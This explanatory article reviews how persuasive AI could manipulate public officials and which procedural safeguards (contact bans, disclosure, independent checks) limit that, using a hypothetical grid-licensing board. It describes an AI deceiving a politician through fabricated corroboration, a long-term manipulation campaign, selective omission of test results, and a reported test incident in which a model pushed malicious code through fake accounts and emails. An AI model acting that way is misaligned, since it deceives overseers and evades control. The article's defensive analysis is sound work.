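# Procedural safeguards against AI manipulation of officials

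## What the safeguards are and what they are meant to prevent

Procedural safeguards against AI manipulation of officials are rules about who may communicate with a public decision-maker and when, and how those communications are recorded and checked. They are meant to stop an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or a person or firm using one, from steering a public decision by deceiving officials, exploiting their biases or selecting facts to mislead them. Courts, regulators and legislatures developed most of these rules to deal with human lobbyists, fraudsters and salesmen. It is unclear how well the rules will work against AI systems, because these can already out-persuade expert humans in written conversation and may become much better at it.

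An official is anyone who has the authority to make a public decision: a regulator, minister, legislator, judge, civil servant or member of an oversight board. This includes both a caseworker who decides a single asylum claim and a minister who signs a national energy plan. The persuader is the AI system, or the person or firm using one, that pushes for a particular decision.

### How AI influence reaches an official

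AI output can reach an official by three routes. First, someone outside the institution may use AI to draft a letter, public comment or legal brief and submit it under a human or company name. Second, the official may have direct contact with an AI system, asking it questions and follow-ups with no person or process in between. Third, the file the official relies on to make a decision may contain AI-supplied analysis, meaning forecasts, evidence summaries, risk assessments or legal arguments that an AI system produced wholly or largely.

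Conversation with AI has caused the most concern. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a study written mainly at Google DeepMind, gives three reasons to treat it as a new kind of risk. A chatbot can adjust its approach to each reply, it can work in small steps over a long exchange, and humans review at most a small fraction of what such systems write. The analysis also covers AI text that one person passes on word for word to persuade another, so it applies to outside submissions too. A report in the file cannot adapt to its reader, but it is harder to avoid than a chat, which an official can close, because the official can hardly decide a technical case without reading the technical analysis.

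### What officials already do with chatbots

Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day using AI chatbots to structure his thoughts. He enters loose ideas, asks the chatbot to organize them and add two or three more, thinks about the result, and repeats the process four or five times. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, by AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Germany and Switzerland, compares this account with the ministry's reply to a freedom-of-information request for his prompts. The ministry said he had used no chatbots in his function as minister, which is consistent with his own account only if the thinking he does with them is not part of his job.

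Before taking office, South Korean President Lee Jae Myung said he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for research, according to The Business Times' *AI won’t replace the president. It might govern our decisions*. In October 2026, he posted answers from Google's Gemini to rebut critics who did not want the heads of two investigative bodies at cabinet meetings. The Korea Times' *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (2026) reports that opposition politicians then put their own questions to Gemini and got contrary answers. One of them accused Lee of obtaining "a biased answer through a biased question". His office replied that he had only checked facts of law.

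These are anecdotes about prominent men, but administrative records show a similar pattern. Reported uses of generative AI at 11 US federal agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, according to *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The count doesn't show how many of those uses affect a decision.

Caseworkers in Britain's asylum system have two AI tools, one that summarises interview transcripts and one that finds and summarises policy information about the applicant's country. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) estimated that the summaries saved 23 minutes per case and the search tool saved 37. Specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it and rejected 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. A sample of decisions made with the tools was about as good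 as the comparison group's, and no one interviewed for the evaluation felt that a summary had influenced a decision. That last finding deserves little weight, because it rests on a handful of interviews and a caseworker influenced by an omission in a summary would have given the same answer.

Since then the Home Office has given both tools to all its asylum caseworkers, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. The group campaigns against the tools, but it draws on ministers' answers and official replies to information requests. It reports that Home Office experts checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July 2026, compared with all of those generated in the pilot.

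Some governments limit officials' use of AI. Irish civil servants may use certain AI tools, but not to generate answers to members of parliament or the press, according to Hosford (2026), in *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs or the media*. Sweden's government offices block ChatGPT and Claude on work computers except through an in-house platform. They cited information security, not concern about persuasion, according to Computertrends' *Švédská vláda blokuje ChatGPT a Claude na služebních počítačích*, a Czech trade report.

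### Persuasion, manipulation and true statements

The safeguards are meant to protect officials from manipulation without shielding them from good arguments, so they depend on telling the two apart. El-Sayed and colleagues use persuasion as the broad term for influence on a belief or action that a person can at least in theory resist. An AI output is *rationally persuasive* if it is likely to convince people by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is *manipulative* if it is likely to convince them by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information (through deception or a misleading selection of facts), in ways likely to damage the autonomy, quality or integrity of their decision-making. Both definitions depend on the likely effect on the reader, so applying them doesn't require deciding whether a machine has intentions.

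El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice", since most real attempts at persuasion mix the two. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session.

A message made only of true statements is even harder to judge. Suppose an analysis correctly reports that a control system came through forty simulated winter storms without a fault, but omits the simulated heatwaves, in which the system cut power to the wrong district. Each statement is true and relevant, but the analysis as a whole is misleading. El-Sayed and colleagues list this kind of selective reporting, which they call cherry-picking, among the mechanisms that can make AI output manipulative. They also grant that anyone who communicates has to structure the information somehow, and even honest summaries leave things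 out. A summary is cherry-picked if the missing material would have changed the reader's mind. An official who reads only the document cannot see that material, so he cannot tell whether the summary is honest, however carefully he reads.

Requiring AI systems to be truthful gives only limited protection against manipulation. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) borrow a distinction between narrow truthfulness, which means not stating falsehoods, and broad truthfulness, which also means not misleading people with true statements. They judge the broad kind more desirable but the narrow kind more feasible. They also expect people to find it harder to verify what AI systems tell them as the systems grow more powerful, and they note that an AI system can draft many messages and send the one most likely to persuade. It can do this using only true statements.

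Skew can arise even when no one is trying to persuade the official. In one small test by AlgorithmWatch, a chatbot drafted replies to two German politicians' offices that had asked what the evidence on AI regulation most strongly supports. To the centre-left office, which favoured strong rules, it wrote that the evidence favoured strong rules, and to the centre-right office, which had doubts, it wrote that the evidence favoured caution. It gave its confidence as medium in both replies. Many similar changes of wording made no difference, so the test shows that such reversals happen but not how often. AlgorithmWatch calls this sort of output "accurate-but-skewed", and an official who checked each fact in either reply might have found nothing to correct.

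### Why procedure, and which procedures

One response to AI manipulation is to get better at judging content, for instance by training software to flag manipulative text. El-Sayed and colleagues discuss such classifiers, and concede that the simplest ones are a weak defence against someone determined to evade them. The other response is to use procedural safeguards, which are rules about who may communicate, when, on what record and with what checks. These rules do not depend on judging the content of a message. A judge who may not take private calls from one side, for example, never has to work out whether a particular call was improper. This is useful when the persuader may be cleverer than the official, because the rule works however skilled the caller is, provided the caller has no other way to reach the judge.

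A rule that applies regardless of content blocks good reasons along with bad ones. A procedure may also fail to act as a safeguard. AlgorithmWatch found that official guidance in several countries requires "human oversight" of AI output without specifying what the human must do, so someone could comply by skimming the output and approving it.

Six procedures come up most often, each with an older human problem behind it.

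- Limits on direct AI contact bar or ration conversation between an AI system and the deciding official. Their model is the restriction on *ex parte* communication (contact with a decision-maker about a pending matter, off the record and without the other parties), a remedy for secret lobbying.
- Under a disclosure rule, whoever files a submission must state whether AI generated it. Regulators already had trouble with fake comments, sent in bulk or under the names of people who never wrote them.
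- Independent verification puts an analysis in front of people, data and tools that its supplier did not choose or influence. Bad expert evidence, paid for by one side, is the old complaint here.
- Adversarial briefing gives the official an opposing case, prepared by someone whose job is to find the flaws in the first. It is a cure for groupthink, the habit of close-knit groups of no longer looking for reasons against the view they share.
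- Rotation replaces or randomly reassigns the officials who handle a matter. A bribe buys less when nobody knows who will hold the file next year.
- A cooling-off period is a compulsory wait between hearing a case and making a binding decision. Consumer law uses it against high-pressure selling, typically on the doorstep.

Independent verification and adversarial briefing involve people judging content, but they are procedural because the check happens every time, whether or not anyone finds the analysis suspicious.

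### The grid case

In a hypothetical case, a developer asks a five-member safety board for permission to let its new AI system run part of a power grid, balancing supply and demand for a region of two million people. Three votes decide the outcome. The application relies on a twelve-chapter safety analysis that includes failure forecasts, simulations of past storms and a review of the research. The AI system wrote most of the analysis, and the developer's engineers read and signed it. The developer also offers board members a chat window where the same system will answer questions about the analysis. During a sixty-day public comment period, the board receives several thousand comments, many of them fluent and none labeled as AI-written. The board then holds a hearing and votes.

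Much of this is close to current practice. The US Department of Energy has announced a demonstration in which AI converted a reactor safety analysis into documents for a commercial nuclear licence. The tool wrote a 208-page chapter in about a day, where a team would typically need four to six weeks, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). An expert reviewer thought the chapter was about what one would expect of a first version. Idaho National Laboratory (2025) had earlier announced a project with Microsoft to generate safety analysis reports, and *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) is a later case study of AI-written nuclear safety documents. Unlike the system in the grid case, which describes itself, the AI tools in these projects describe reactors.

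The board can make two kinds of mistake. If it approves an unsafe system, the region may lose power in a cold week and people may die, and the human operators who could have stepped in may be out of practice. If it refuses a safe one, the region keeps older controls that cost more and fail more often, causing blackouts that the new system would have prevented. Few people will trace those blackouts to the board. Manipulation can lead to either mistake, since a rival supplier might want a refusal as much as the developer wants approval.

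A small change in a member's estimate of the risk may be enough to change her vote. Let *p* be the probability, in her judgement, that the system is unsafe, *A* the harm from approving an unsafe system and *R* the harm from refusing a safe one. Approval has the lower expected harm when *pA* < (1 − *p*)*R*, that is, when *p* < *R*/(*A* + *R*). If wrongful approval is twenty times as harmful as wrongful refusal, the threshold is 1/21, a little under 5%. A member who would put the risk at 8% after seeing all the tests should vote no. If leaving out the heatwave results lowers her estimate to 4%, she should vote yes, and her reasoning from what she was shown would be sound.

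If the board refused all AI input, human authors would have to redo the twelve chapters. At four to six weeks a chapter, a single team writing them one at a time would need 48 to 72 weeks, and the region would have to wait. The board's own staff would also give up tools that might speed up their checking, as the Home Office tools speed up asylum work. And the developer's engineers could leave out the heatwaves just as easily when writing without AI.

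## How persuasive AI is now and what a far more capable persuader would add

In written conversation, AI systems now change people's minds more than skilled human persuaders do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. Most of the researchers work at Oxford University or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The team registered the design of each experiment before collecting data, which made it harder to pick a flattering comparison afterwards.

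### AI against expert persuaders

In each of the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100, had a text chat with a human or an AI persuader, and then rated the proposal again. The typical chat lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. Success is measured by the percentage-point shift, which is the change in average agreement, here relative to a control group that chatted with an AI about something neutral. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by supplying information.

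The human experts had an incentive to try hard, because the best in each group could win £1,000. The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who had competed at the same task over three weeks. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They picked the proposals they expected to argue best and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The canvassers, who raise money for charities for a living, had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

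| Human persuaders | Their shift (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI shifted opinion by about 13 points (nearly 14 in the first two experiments alone), roughly 1.5 times as much as the debaters did. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. Hackenburg and colleagues found no individual human who matched the AI's average, and the best had an estimated shift of 9.9 points.

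That persuader was a coached debater. For the second experiment, 43 debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation but gained only 1.0 point in persuasiveness, too little to distinguish from chance. In the same experiment, the debaters trailed the AI by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after.

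In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a chat with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Relative to the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6% of the bonus and the AI increased them by 21.3%.

The AI seems to be more persuasive because it says more. It averaged 294 words per reply, against 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Across the groups and models in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could detect no difference between AI and human persuaders. When they slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, its lead over the coached debaters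 disappeared. The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number, and the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

These were text conversations between strangers, and the people being persuaded were paid volunteers. The expert debaters also couldn't paste in prepared passages, because the researchers had disabled copying and pasting to keep AI text out of the human messages. A doctor writing to her own patient, or a lobbyist who has known a minister for ten years, might do much better than these debaters did.

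### Why earlier experiments found no AI advantage

A year earlier, by contrast, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign videos in two survey experiments with 10,417 people. In the first, a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants moved opinion by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and the chatbot moved it by 0.36. The second used campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues. The ads did slightly better than the chatbot on one measure and about equally well on the other.

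Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, then tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that the chatbots were more persuasive than the ads. On tuition, the chatbots raised the share of people in favour by 20 percentage points, against 13.5 for a video ad. On the minimum wage, the figures were about 14 and 6, but that comparison is weaker because a technical fault had left the ad blank. The researchers instead used the ad's effect from the 2025 work, adjusted for differences between the samples.

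In the 2025 round, the chatbots were older Claude models instructed to listen, build rapport, acknowledge emotions and use simple language, an approach based on training for door-to-door canvassers. They wrote about 260 to 280 words in a typical conversation. The 2026 chatbots were instructed either simply to persuade or to persuade with information, and they wrote 614 to 757 words. This increase fits the idea that longer text is more persuasive, but the models and instructions also changed, so the contribution of each is unknown. Both rounds also compared a conversation with a video. The expert comparison is a better guide to how AI compares with human skill, because both sides used the same medium.

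The 2026 benchmark also gives some reason to doubt that more information always persuades better. Telling the models to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11. Chen and colleagues had an AI model rate thousands of the conversations. Those that urged people to take concrete action produced larger shifts, but those with more named sources and numbers did not. Nobody assigned these styles at random, so the chatbots may have urged action mainly on people who were already changing their minds.

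### From the public to officials

Officials usually know more about the matter in front of them than survey participants do, and knowledge seems to help a little. In the expert comparison, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among less informed participants and 5.4 among better informed ones. But these participants came from the general public, and a board member who has spent twenty years running power grids knows far more about them than even the better informed participants would. Political engagement may not help at all. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots shifted voters who followed the news or took an interest in politics as much as they shifted others.

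Aldahoul and colleagues also found that the effect depended on instructions. They detected no effect in ordinary conversation, but the same models shifted opinion by more than 10 points relative to that baseline when told to argue one side. On that evidence, a board member who asks a general-purpose chatbot about grid safety runs less risk than one who uses a chat window the applicant controls.

Elected politicians don't seem to weigh evidence more objectively than voters do. The Living Library's *The role of evidence in politics* describes survey experiments that Martin Baekgaard and colleagues ran with 954 Danish politicians. They showed the politicians performance figures for two suppliers of a public service and asked which had done better. Only one answer was correct, but many politicians interpreted the figures to fit the attitudes they already held. Aarhus University's *Attitudes trump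 facts in Danish politics* reports the same pattern for schools, road maintenance and rehabilitation after surgery, and largely the same pattern among ordinary voters. Adding more figures strengthened the influence of prior attitudes, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

One way this happens, according to Christensen and Moynihan, is that people play down information that does not support the conclusion they want. That should make a politician hard to move against her convictions, even with a great deal of material. It probably also makes her easy to move further in the direction she already leans, because she will not look hard at welcome evidence. The Danish politicians were reading fixed figures, but an AI in conversation can answer each objection as it comes up. That may partly explain how the AI in the expert comparison converted nearly half of its opponents.

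Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and found them at least as prone to common decision-making errors as other people. The politicians favoured whichever policy the task presented as the status quo, and their judgements of risk changed with the wording. An applicant could exploit the effect of wording without saying anything false, since "the system runs without a fault 99.5% of the time" and "the system is in a fault state for 44 hours a year" describe the same grid. The study did not cover civil servants or judges, who often have to give written reasons that a court can review, which may make them more careful.

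Most of the persuasion experiments asked for opinions, whereas a safety board has to answer questions of fact, such as whether the control system fails in a heatwave. A quiz experiment by Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), reported in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, is closer to the board's task. It paid people for correct answers while a persuader tried to steer them towards the right answer or a wrong one. People working alone got 70% right. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the persuader, they got 82% right when it argued for the right answer and 55% when it argued for a wrong one. With human persuaders, who earned money for succeeding, the figures were 78% and 62%. Paying people to be accurate therefore did not protect them from the model, which was already old by 2026. However, the rules forbade participants to look anything up, which officials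 can do.

A board member also has to act on her opinion, and persuading someone to act may differ from changing her mind. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI models asked British adults to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions moved mainly among people who had disagreed, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed. A developer that needs three votes might therefore do better to embolden members who already lean toward its position than to argue with the doubters. These results may not carry over to board members, however, because signing a petition carries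 little risk and a vote on grid safety can end a career.

Officials are easier targets than voters in one respect, because a regulator must read what the parties to a proceeding submit, while a political campaign has to pay to get anyone to talk to its chatbot. Chen and colleagues concluded in 2025 that this cost limited the threat to elections more than any lack of persuasive skill.

A majority vote can also magnify differences in persuasive skill. Suppose that all five members of the grid board start out opposed, and that each independently changes her mind at the same rate as opponents in the expert comparison. Human persuaders converted 24% to 34% of opponents there, which would give them a 9% to 22% chance of winning at least three votes for approval. The AI converted 48%, which would give it a 46% chance. Real members would surely be harder to convert than survey participants, and they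 talk to one another, so the exact numbers are unreliable. But the AI's advantage is larger for the board than for a single member.

### Four abilities of a far more capable persuader

A far more capable persuader might supply more relevant material per minute, choose better which truths to tell, have a better model of the individual, or plan over months and across many people.

Current systems already have the first ability to some degree. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier set of experiments with 76,977 participants, in which each additional claim was associated with an estimated further shift of 0.3 points. Reading speed limits how many claims a person can take in, so a better persuader would have to make more relevant ones. If a board member's one worry were, for example, whether operators can take back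 control in time, such a system would find that out in two questions and spend the rest of the conversation on it.

Selecting which true facts to present matters more when the target is an official, because officials' staff check facts. The methods that made models more persuasive in the 2025 experiments also made them less accurate, which gives fact-checkers errors to find. But the expert comparison found accurate and inaccurate claims about equally persuasive, so a persuader with plenty of true material would lose little by dropping the false claims. If the grid system has forty true findings and its summary has room for ten, it can choose the ten in about 848 million ways. A persuader that could predict a reader's reaction to each selection would send the most persuasive one. The 2025 experiments tested a crude version of this, in which one model drafted at least twelve replies at every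 turn and a second model picked the one it predicted would persuade most. This added 2.3 points for the open-source models and less than one point for the leading commercial ones.

Tailoring arguments to the individual has so far made AI surprisingly little more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some of the 2025 models the participant's initial view and the reasons for it, and in some versions also age, party and other personal details. This increased persuasion by an average of 0.4 points, and by less than one point with every method. But these profiles were short. An official leaves a long public record of speeches, votes and written decisions, and a system that has worked with her for a year has also seen which arguments she accepts and which she rejects. It is unknown whether this information would help much more than a short profile.

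These experiments don't measure the fourth ability, because in all of them a single persuader talked to one person at a time, and none gave it a plan to carry out over months. In the grid case, an AI with this ability might begin a year before the application. It could help the board's engineers with unrelated work so that they come to rely on it, supply a trade journal with sound articles about the danger of old controls, and draft comments for residents who really want cheaper power. Each step could be honest and useful in itself. By the hearing, a board member would have heard the same view from her staff, her reading and the public, and would reasonably count them as separate sources.

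### How high the ceiling is

Some people expect these abilities to run into diminishing returns. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a model trained with ten times as much computing power would gain about 1.6 points of persuasion, and one with a hundred times as much about 3.2. Among commercial models alone, they found no reliable gain from size. Differences between these models came more from how developers refined them after the initial training. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be of equal size differed by 3.5 points. The expert comparison also plots persuasion against the logarithm of the number of claims, so each further gain of about the same size requires doubling the number of claims.

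People are also hard to predict. Someone's conclusions from a conversation depend on her mood, how well she slept and what a colleague said at lunch, and no persuader can observe all of that. In the quiz, some participants went along with Claude 10% of the time and others 100%. This unpredictability is especially a problem for long plans. If a plan needs six people to react as predicted, and each has an 80% chance of doing so, it succeeds about a quarter of the time. A planner that watches the results and adjusts would do better, but it would still depend on people it can't fully predict.

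The other side thinks a persuasive AI is more likely to resemble a trusted adviser than the salesman with a clever pitch that people imagine. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay posted on a forum for AI safety research, gives the example of a politician whose AI has been right again and again, including once when he ignored its warning and suffered for it. It then tells him that a longtime aide is working against him. Staff memos and a think-tank report seem to confirm this, but they too trace back to the AI. He has no more reason to doubt this claim than the hundreds of surprising claims that turned out to be true. Officials who insist on doubting such a system will also work more slowly than rivals who trust it.

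The politician in this story is acting reasonably. Let *q* be the probability that a claim from the system is right, *c* the staff time needed to check it, and *L* the loss, measured in the same units, if a wrong claim goes unchecked. Checking is worthwhile when (1 − *q*)*L* > *c*. If a check takes two days of staff time and the system is right 90% of the time, a claim is worth checking if the loss from its being wrong would exceed 20 days' work. At 99% the threshold is 200 days, and at 99.9% it is 2,000. A sensible official will therefore check fewer claims as the system's record improves. The calculation treats every claim as equally likely to be wrong, which makes sense for honest mistakes, but a manipulator can save its one misleading claim for the decision that matters most.

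The essay describes a scenario and reports no experiment. It assumes an AI that is trying hard to deceive and institutions that have taken no precautions, and its author doesn't expect even that AI to convince people of just anything, such as that 1 + 1 = 3. There is also some evidence that people can lose trust in an AI that misleads them. In the quiz, participants sometimes stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, and afterward they went along with Claude 60% of the time, down from 73%. Liu and colleagues found no such drop with human persuaders. Claude's advantage over humans also shrank by about a point with every question. But Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time, so people had far more chances to catch it than they would with an adviser that misled them once in five hundred answers.

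The case for a ceiling on persuasion is fairly strong for a single conversation with a stranger, which is what the experiments measure. They provide much less evidence about someone who has been an adviser for two years, and the argument from trust seems more convincing there, although it is untested. Even a low ceiling might not protect the grid board, because leaving out the heatwave results takes no superhuman skill and could be enough to change a member's vote from no to yes.

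### A test for safeguards

Nobody knows how persuasive AI could become, so it would be unwise to rely on a safeguard that works only against persuaders of about today's skill. The test for each safeguard is therefore whether it depends on someone noticing the manipulation or works however skilled the persuader is.

The grid board could tell its members to report any answer in the developer's chat window that seems misleading, but this works only if a member notices, and people seem to be bad at noticing. Participants in the expert comparison could barely tell when their partner was making things up, and the quiz takers who saw through Claude were already sure of the right answer. Like the ban on private calls to a judge, closing the chat window would work against even a brilliant persuader, as long as the developer has no other way to reach the members.

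Many safeguards rely on someone noticing a problem at some steps but not others, so the test has to be applied to each step. Suppose the board requires its own engineers to rerun the developer's simulations. The rerun happens whether or not anyone is suspicious, but if the engineers use the developer's list of weather conditions, someone still has to notice that it omits heatwaves. If the board sets its own list before any application arrives, and includes heatwaves, the engineers will test for them without anyone having to notice that the developer left them out.

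## Limiting direct contact between AI systems and officials

The grid board could close the developer's chat window, or keep it open and restrict who uses it, for how long and in what form. Both options have precedents in the rules for human advocates. Those rules deal mainly with secrecy, but an AI system that writes 294 words in under a second may also need limits on volume.

### The US ban on private contact

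In the United States, a strict ban on *ex parte* communications covers formal proceedings, which an agency must decide on the record after a hearing. Under section 557(d) of title 5 of the US Code, which Congress added in 1976, no "interested person outside the agency" may make such a communication about the merits of the case to anyone likely to take part in the decision, including agency members, staff, and the administrative law judges who preside over hearings (Office of the Federal Register, *Administrative Procedure Act*). These officials may not start such a communication either. The ban also covers anyone who knowingly causes the contact, so a company can't avoid it by sending someone else.

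A federal appeals court explained in *Electric Power Supply Association v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2004) that the terms are broad. An interested person is anyone with a greater interest in the proceeding than the general public has, including competitors, public officials and campaign groups. The ban does not cover communications that all the parties had reasonable notice of beforehand. People may still ask when a decision is due, but Congress warned in its reports on the law that even this question can be a subtle attempt at influence, and advised officials to treat doubtful cases as banned.

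An official who receives or makes a banned communication must put it on the public record, along with any reply. If it was spoken, the official summarises it in a memorandum. The other parties can then answer it. If a party knowingly broke the rule, the agency may require it to show why its claim should not be dismissed, denied or otherwise penalised. The ban starts no later than the public notice of a hearing, or earlier for anyone who knows the notice is coming.

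If the grid board worked under this law, the chat window would probably be illegal as proposed. Whether the law regards an AI system as a person would matter little, because the developer would be knowingly causing whatever the system wrote. But the developer could fix this by giving the other parties notice and publishing every chat. The chats would then no longer be *ex parte*, because a rival supplier could read them and reply. The US rule prevents secret influence but does not limit persuasive skill, so a board member might still spend an hour with a better persuader than any of the debaters in the experiments.

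### Exceptions and enforcement

The 2004 case arose because the energy regulator wanted an exception for the private "market monitors" it relied on to watch regional electricity markets for unfair dealing. It argued that the ban stopped them from passing on timely information. It proposed to disclose a private conversation with a monitor only if it decided that it had relied on the conversation to reach a decision. The court struck this down because an agency has no power to relax a ban that Congress imposed.

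The court's reasons were legal, but a reliance test would also be a poor safeguard against manipulation because it depends on officials knowing what influenced them. A member whose estimate of the risk has gradually fallen from 8% to 4% may sincerely believe that she reached the new figure on her own.

Enforcement is milder than the wording of the ban suggests. In 1981, the Federal Labor Relations Authority was deciding whether the striking air traffic controllers' union should lose its official status. One of the authority's members had dinner with the president of a teachers' union, who wanted to share his views on the case, and they discussed it for ten or fifteen minutes. The appeals court called such approaches unacceptable but let the authority's decision stand. It considered how serious the contact was, whether it might have affected the outcome, whether the side behind it had gained,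 and whether the opponents had been able to respond. A special hearing had found that the dinner had not affected the decision, and the controllers' union had lost the case.

That kind of inquiry is feasible for one dinner with two witnesses. It would be much harder to work out what had changed a member's mind over six months of conversations with an AI system, even with a complete transcript. A ban on contact is therefore more useful than a remedy that depends on proving influence afterwards.

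### Why the rules for rulemaking are looser

US law has no comparable ban for informal rulemaking, in which an agency writes a general rule after inviting public comments. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, defended this looser approach in a 2014 recommendation. It argued that private meetings allow a more candid exchange, satisfy people's wish to be heard, and bring in sensitive information that agencies might not otherwise get. ACUS also acknowledged the danger that some groups get more access than others, and that if an agency relies on something it heard in private, opponents can't rebut it and courts can't review it.

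ACUS advises agencies to tighten their rules on contact as a rulemaking proceeds. Before an agency publishes a proposed rule, it should not restrict contact. After publication, it should disclose the participants, time, place and content of each private conversation. Once the comment period has closed, it should decide whether to allow private contact. If it relies on significant new information from such contact, it should disclose the information and consider reopening the comment period. This advice is not binding (ACUS, *Adoption of Recommendations*, 2014).

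This approach works partly because lobbyists and agency staff have time for only a few meetings a day. An AI system could hold a long conversation with every engineer at an agency on the same afternoon. A persuader with a long-term plan would also begin at the early stage, which ACUS would leave open. ACUS did tell agencies to avoid wording that would accidentally exclude contact through new technologies, so an agency that follows its advice should at least have a policy that covers chatbots.

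The grid application is closer to a formal case than to a general rule, because one company is asking for one permission. ACUS accepts that stricter limits may be right even in rulemaking when private parties have conflicting claims to a valuable privilege. Deciding when the ban should start is harder for the grid board. If it starts with the notice of a hearing, the developer could spend the previous year talking to the members. The board could avoid this by banning private contact with any company whose systems it expects to license, even before the company applies.

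### Contact rules proposed for AI

A proposal from AI safety research adapts a US government standard for personnel security to companies that are testing new models. Only designated staff could talk to a new model. They would have no power to change the company's computer systems and could never transfer to other jobs in the company, especially those that set its long-term direction. The company would screen them for psychological health and resistance to stress, and repeat the screening every few months. It might also prefer people with little or no online profile, so that the model has less information for identifying them.

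These staff would work in pairs of people from very different backgrounds. In one version, one partner has to approve each answer before the other sees it. They would start with text only, send less than one message every four minutes, and take an hour's break after each hour of contact. The model would keep no long-term memory of them, and a weaker model could reword its answers. Anyone who tried to get around the limits, or to bring colleagues into contact with the model, would lose the post within a day.

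The proposal depends on three stated assumptions. The first is that neither people nor software can easily detect manipulation, though its author considers this only 45% likely. The second is that persuasion takes time, so no short message can immediately overturn someone's judgement. The third is that a person whom the AI has persuaded cannot persuade others as forcefully as the AI can.

For the grid board, the last assumption is the weakest, because a contact engineer can pass on a misleading selection of facts without any special skill. The experiments better support the assumption that persuasion takes time, since the AI gained its advantage by making many claims over a conversation, but nobody has tested a far more capable system.

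The board could copy the basic arrangement by naming two engineers who may question the system but have no vote and no part in drafting the decision. Members would give the engineers written questions to put to the system, and the engineers would file the full answers where every party could read them.

*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) breaks the risk of harmful persuasion into the chance that a person interacts with an AI about the decision, the chance that the AI tries to persuade them, and the chance that it succeeds. If these were, for illustration, 80%, 10% and 40%, the combined risk would be 3.2%. Contact rules that cut the chance of interaction to 5% would reduce the risk to 0.2%. The rules would help even if the AI succeeded every time it tried, because the risk would then be 0.5%, still far below 3.2%.

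The AI may also make contact first. Levy and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It submitted the code from one fake account, endorsed it from another, and then emailed the project's maintainer to press for its acceptance. The maintainer had not contacted the AI, and human vigilance stopped the attack. A board that only forbids its members to consult the system would have no protection against such an email. It would also need to send all outside messages about the case to staff, whoever seems to have written them. Levy and colleagues suggest that organisations using AI agents could switch off the agents' ability to contact people on their own initiative, but the board can't make every developer do that.

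### What text, memory and logging rules add

Text-only rules may protect officials less than they seem to, because AI has already beaten expert persuaders using text. Earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found political video only slightly more persuasive than text. The stronger reason to require text is that it leaves an exact record.

Replacing conversation with single written answers is more promising. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that interactive exchanges were more persuasive than one-off messages when other factors were held constant. The studies varied widely, and many used models that are now old. Still, a system that answers a written question only once can't change its argument in response to the reader's reaction.

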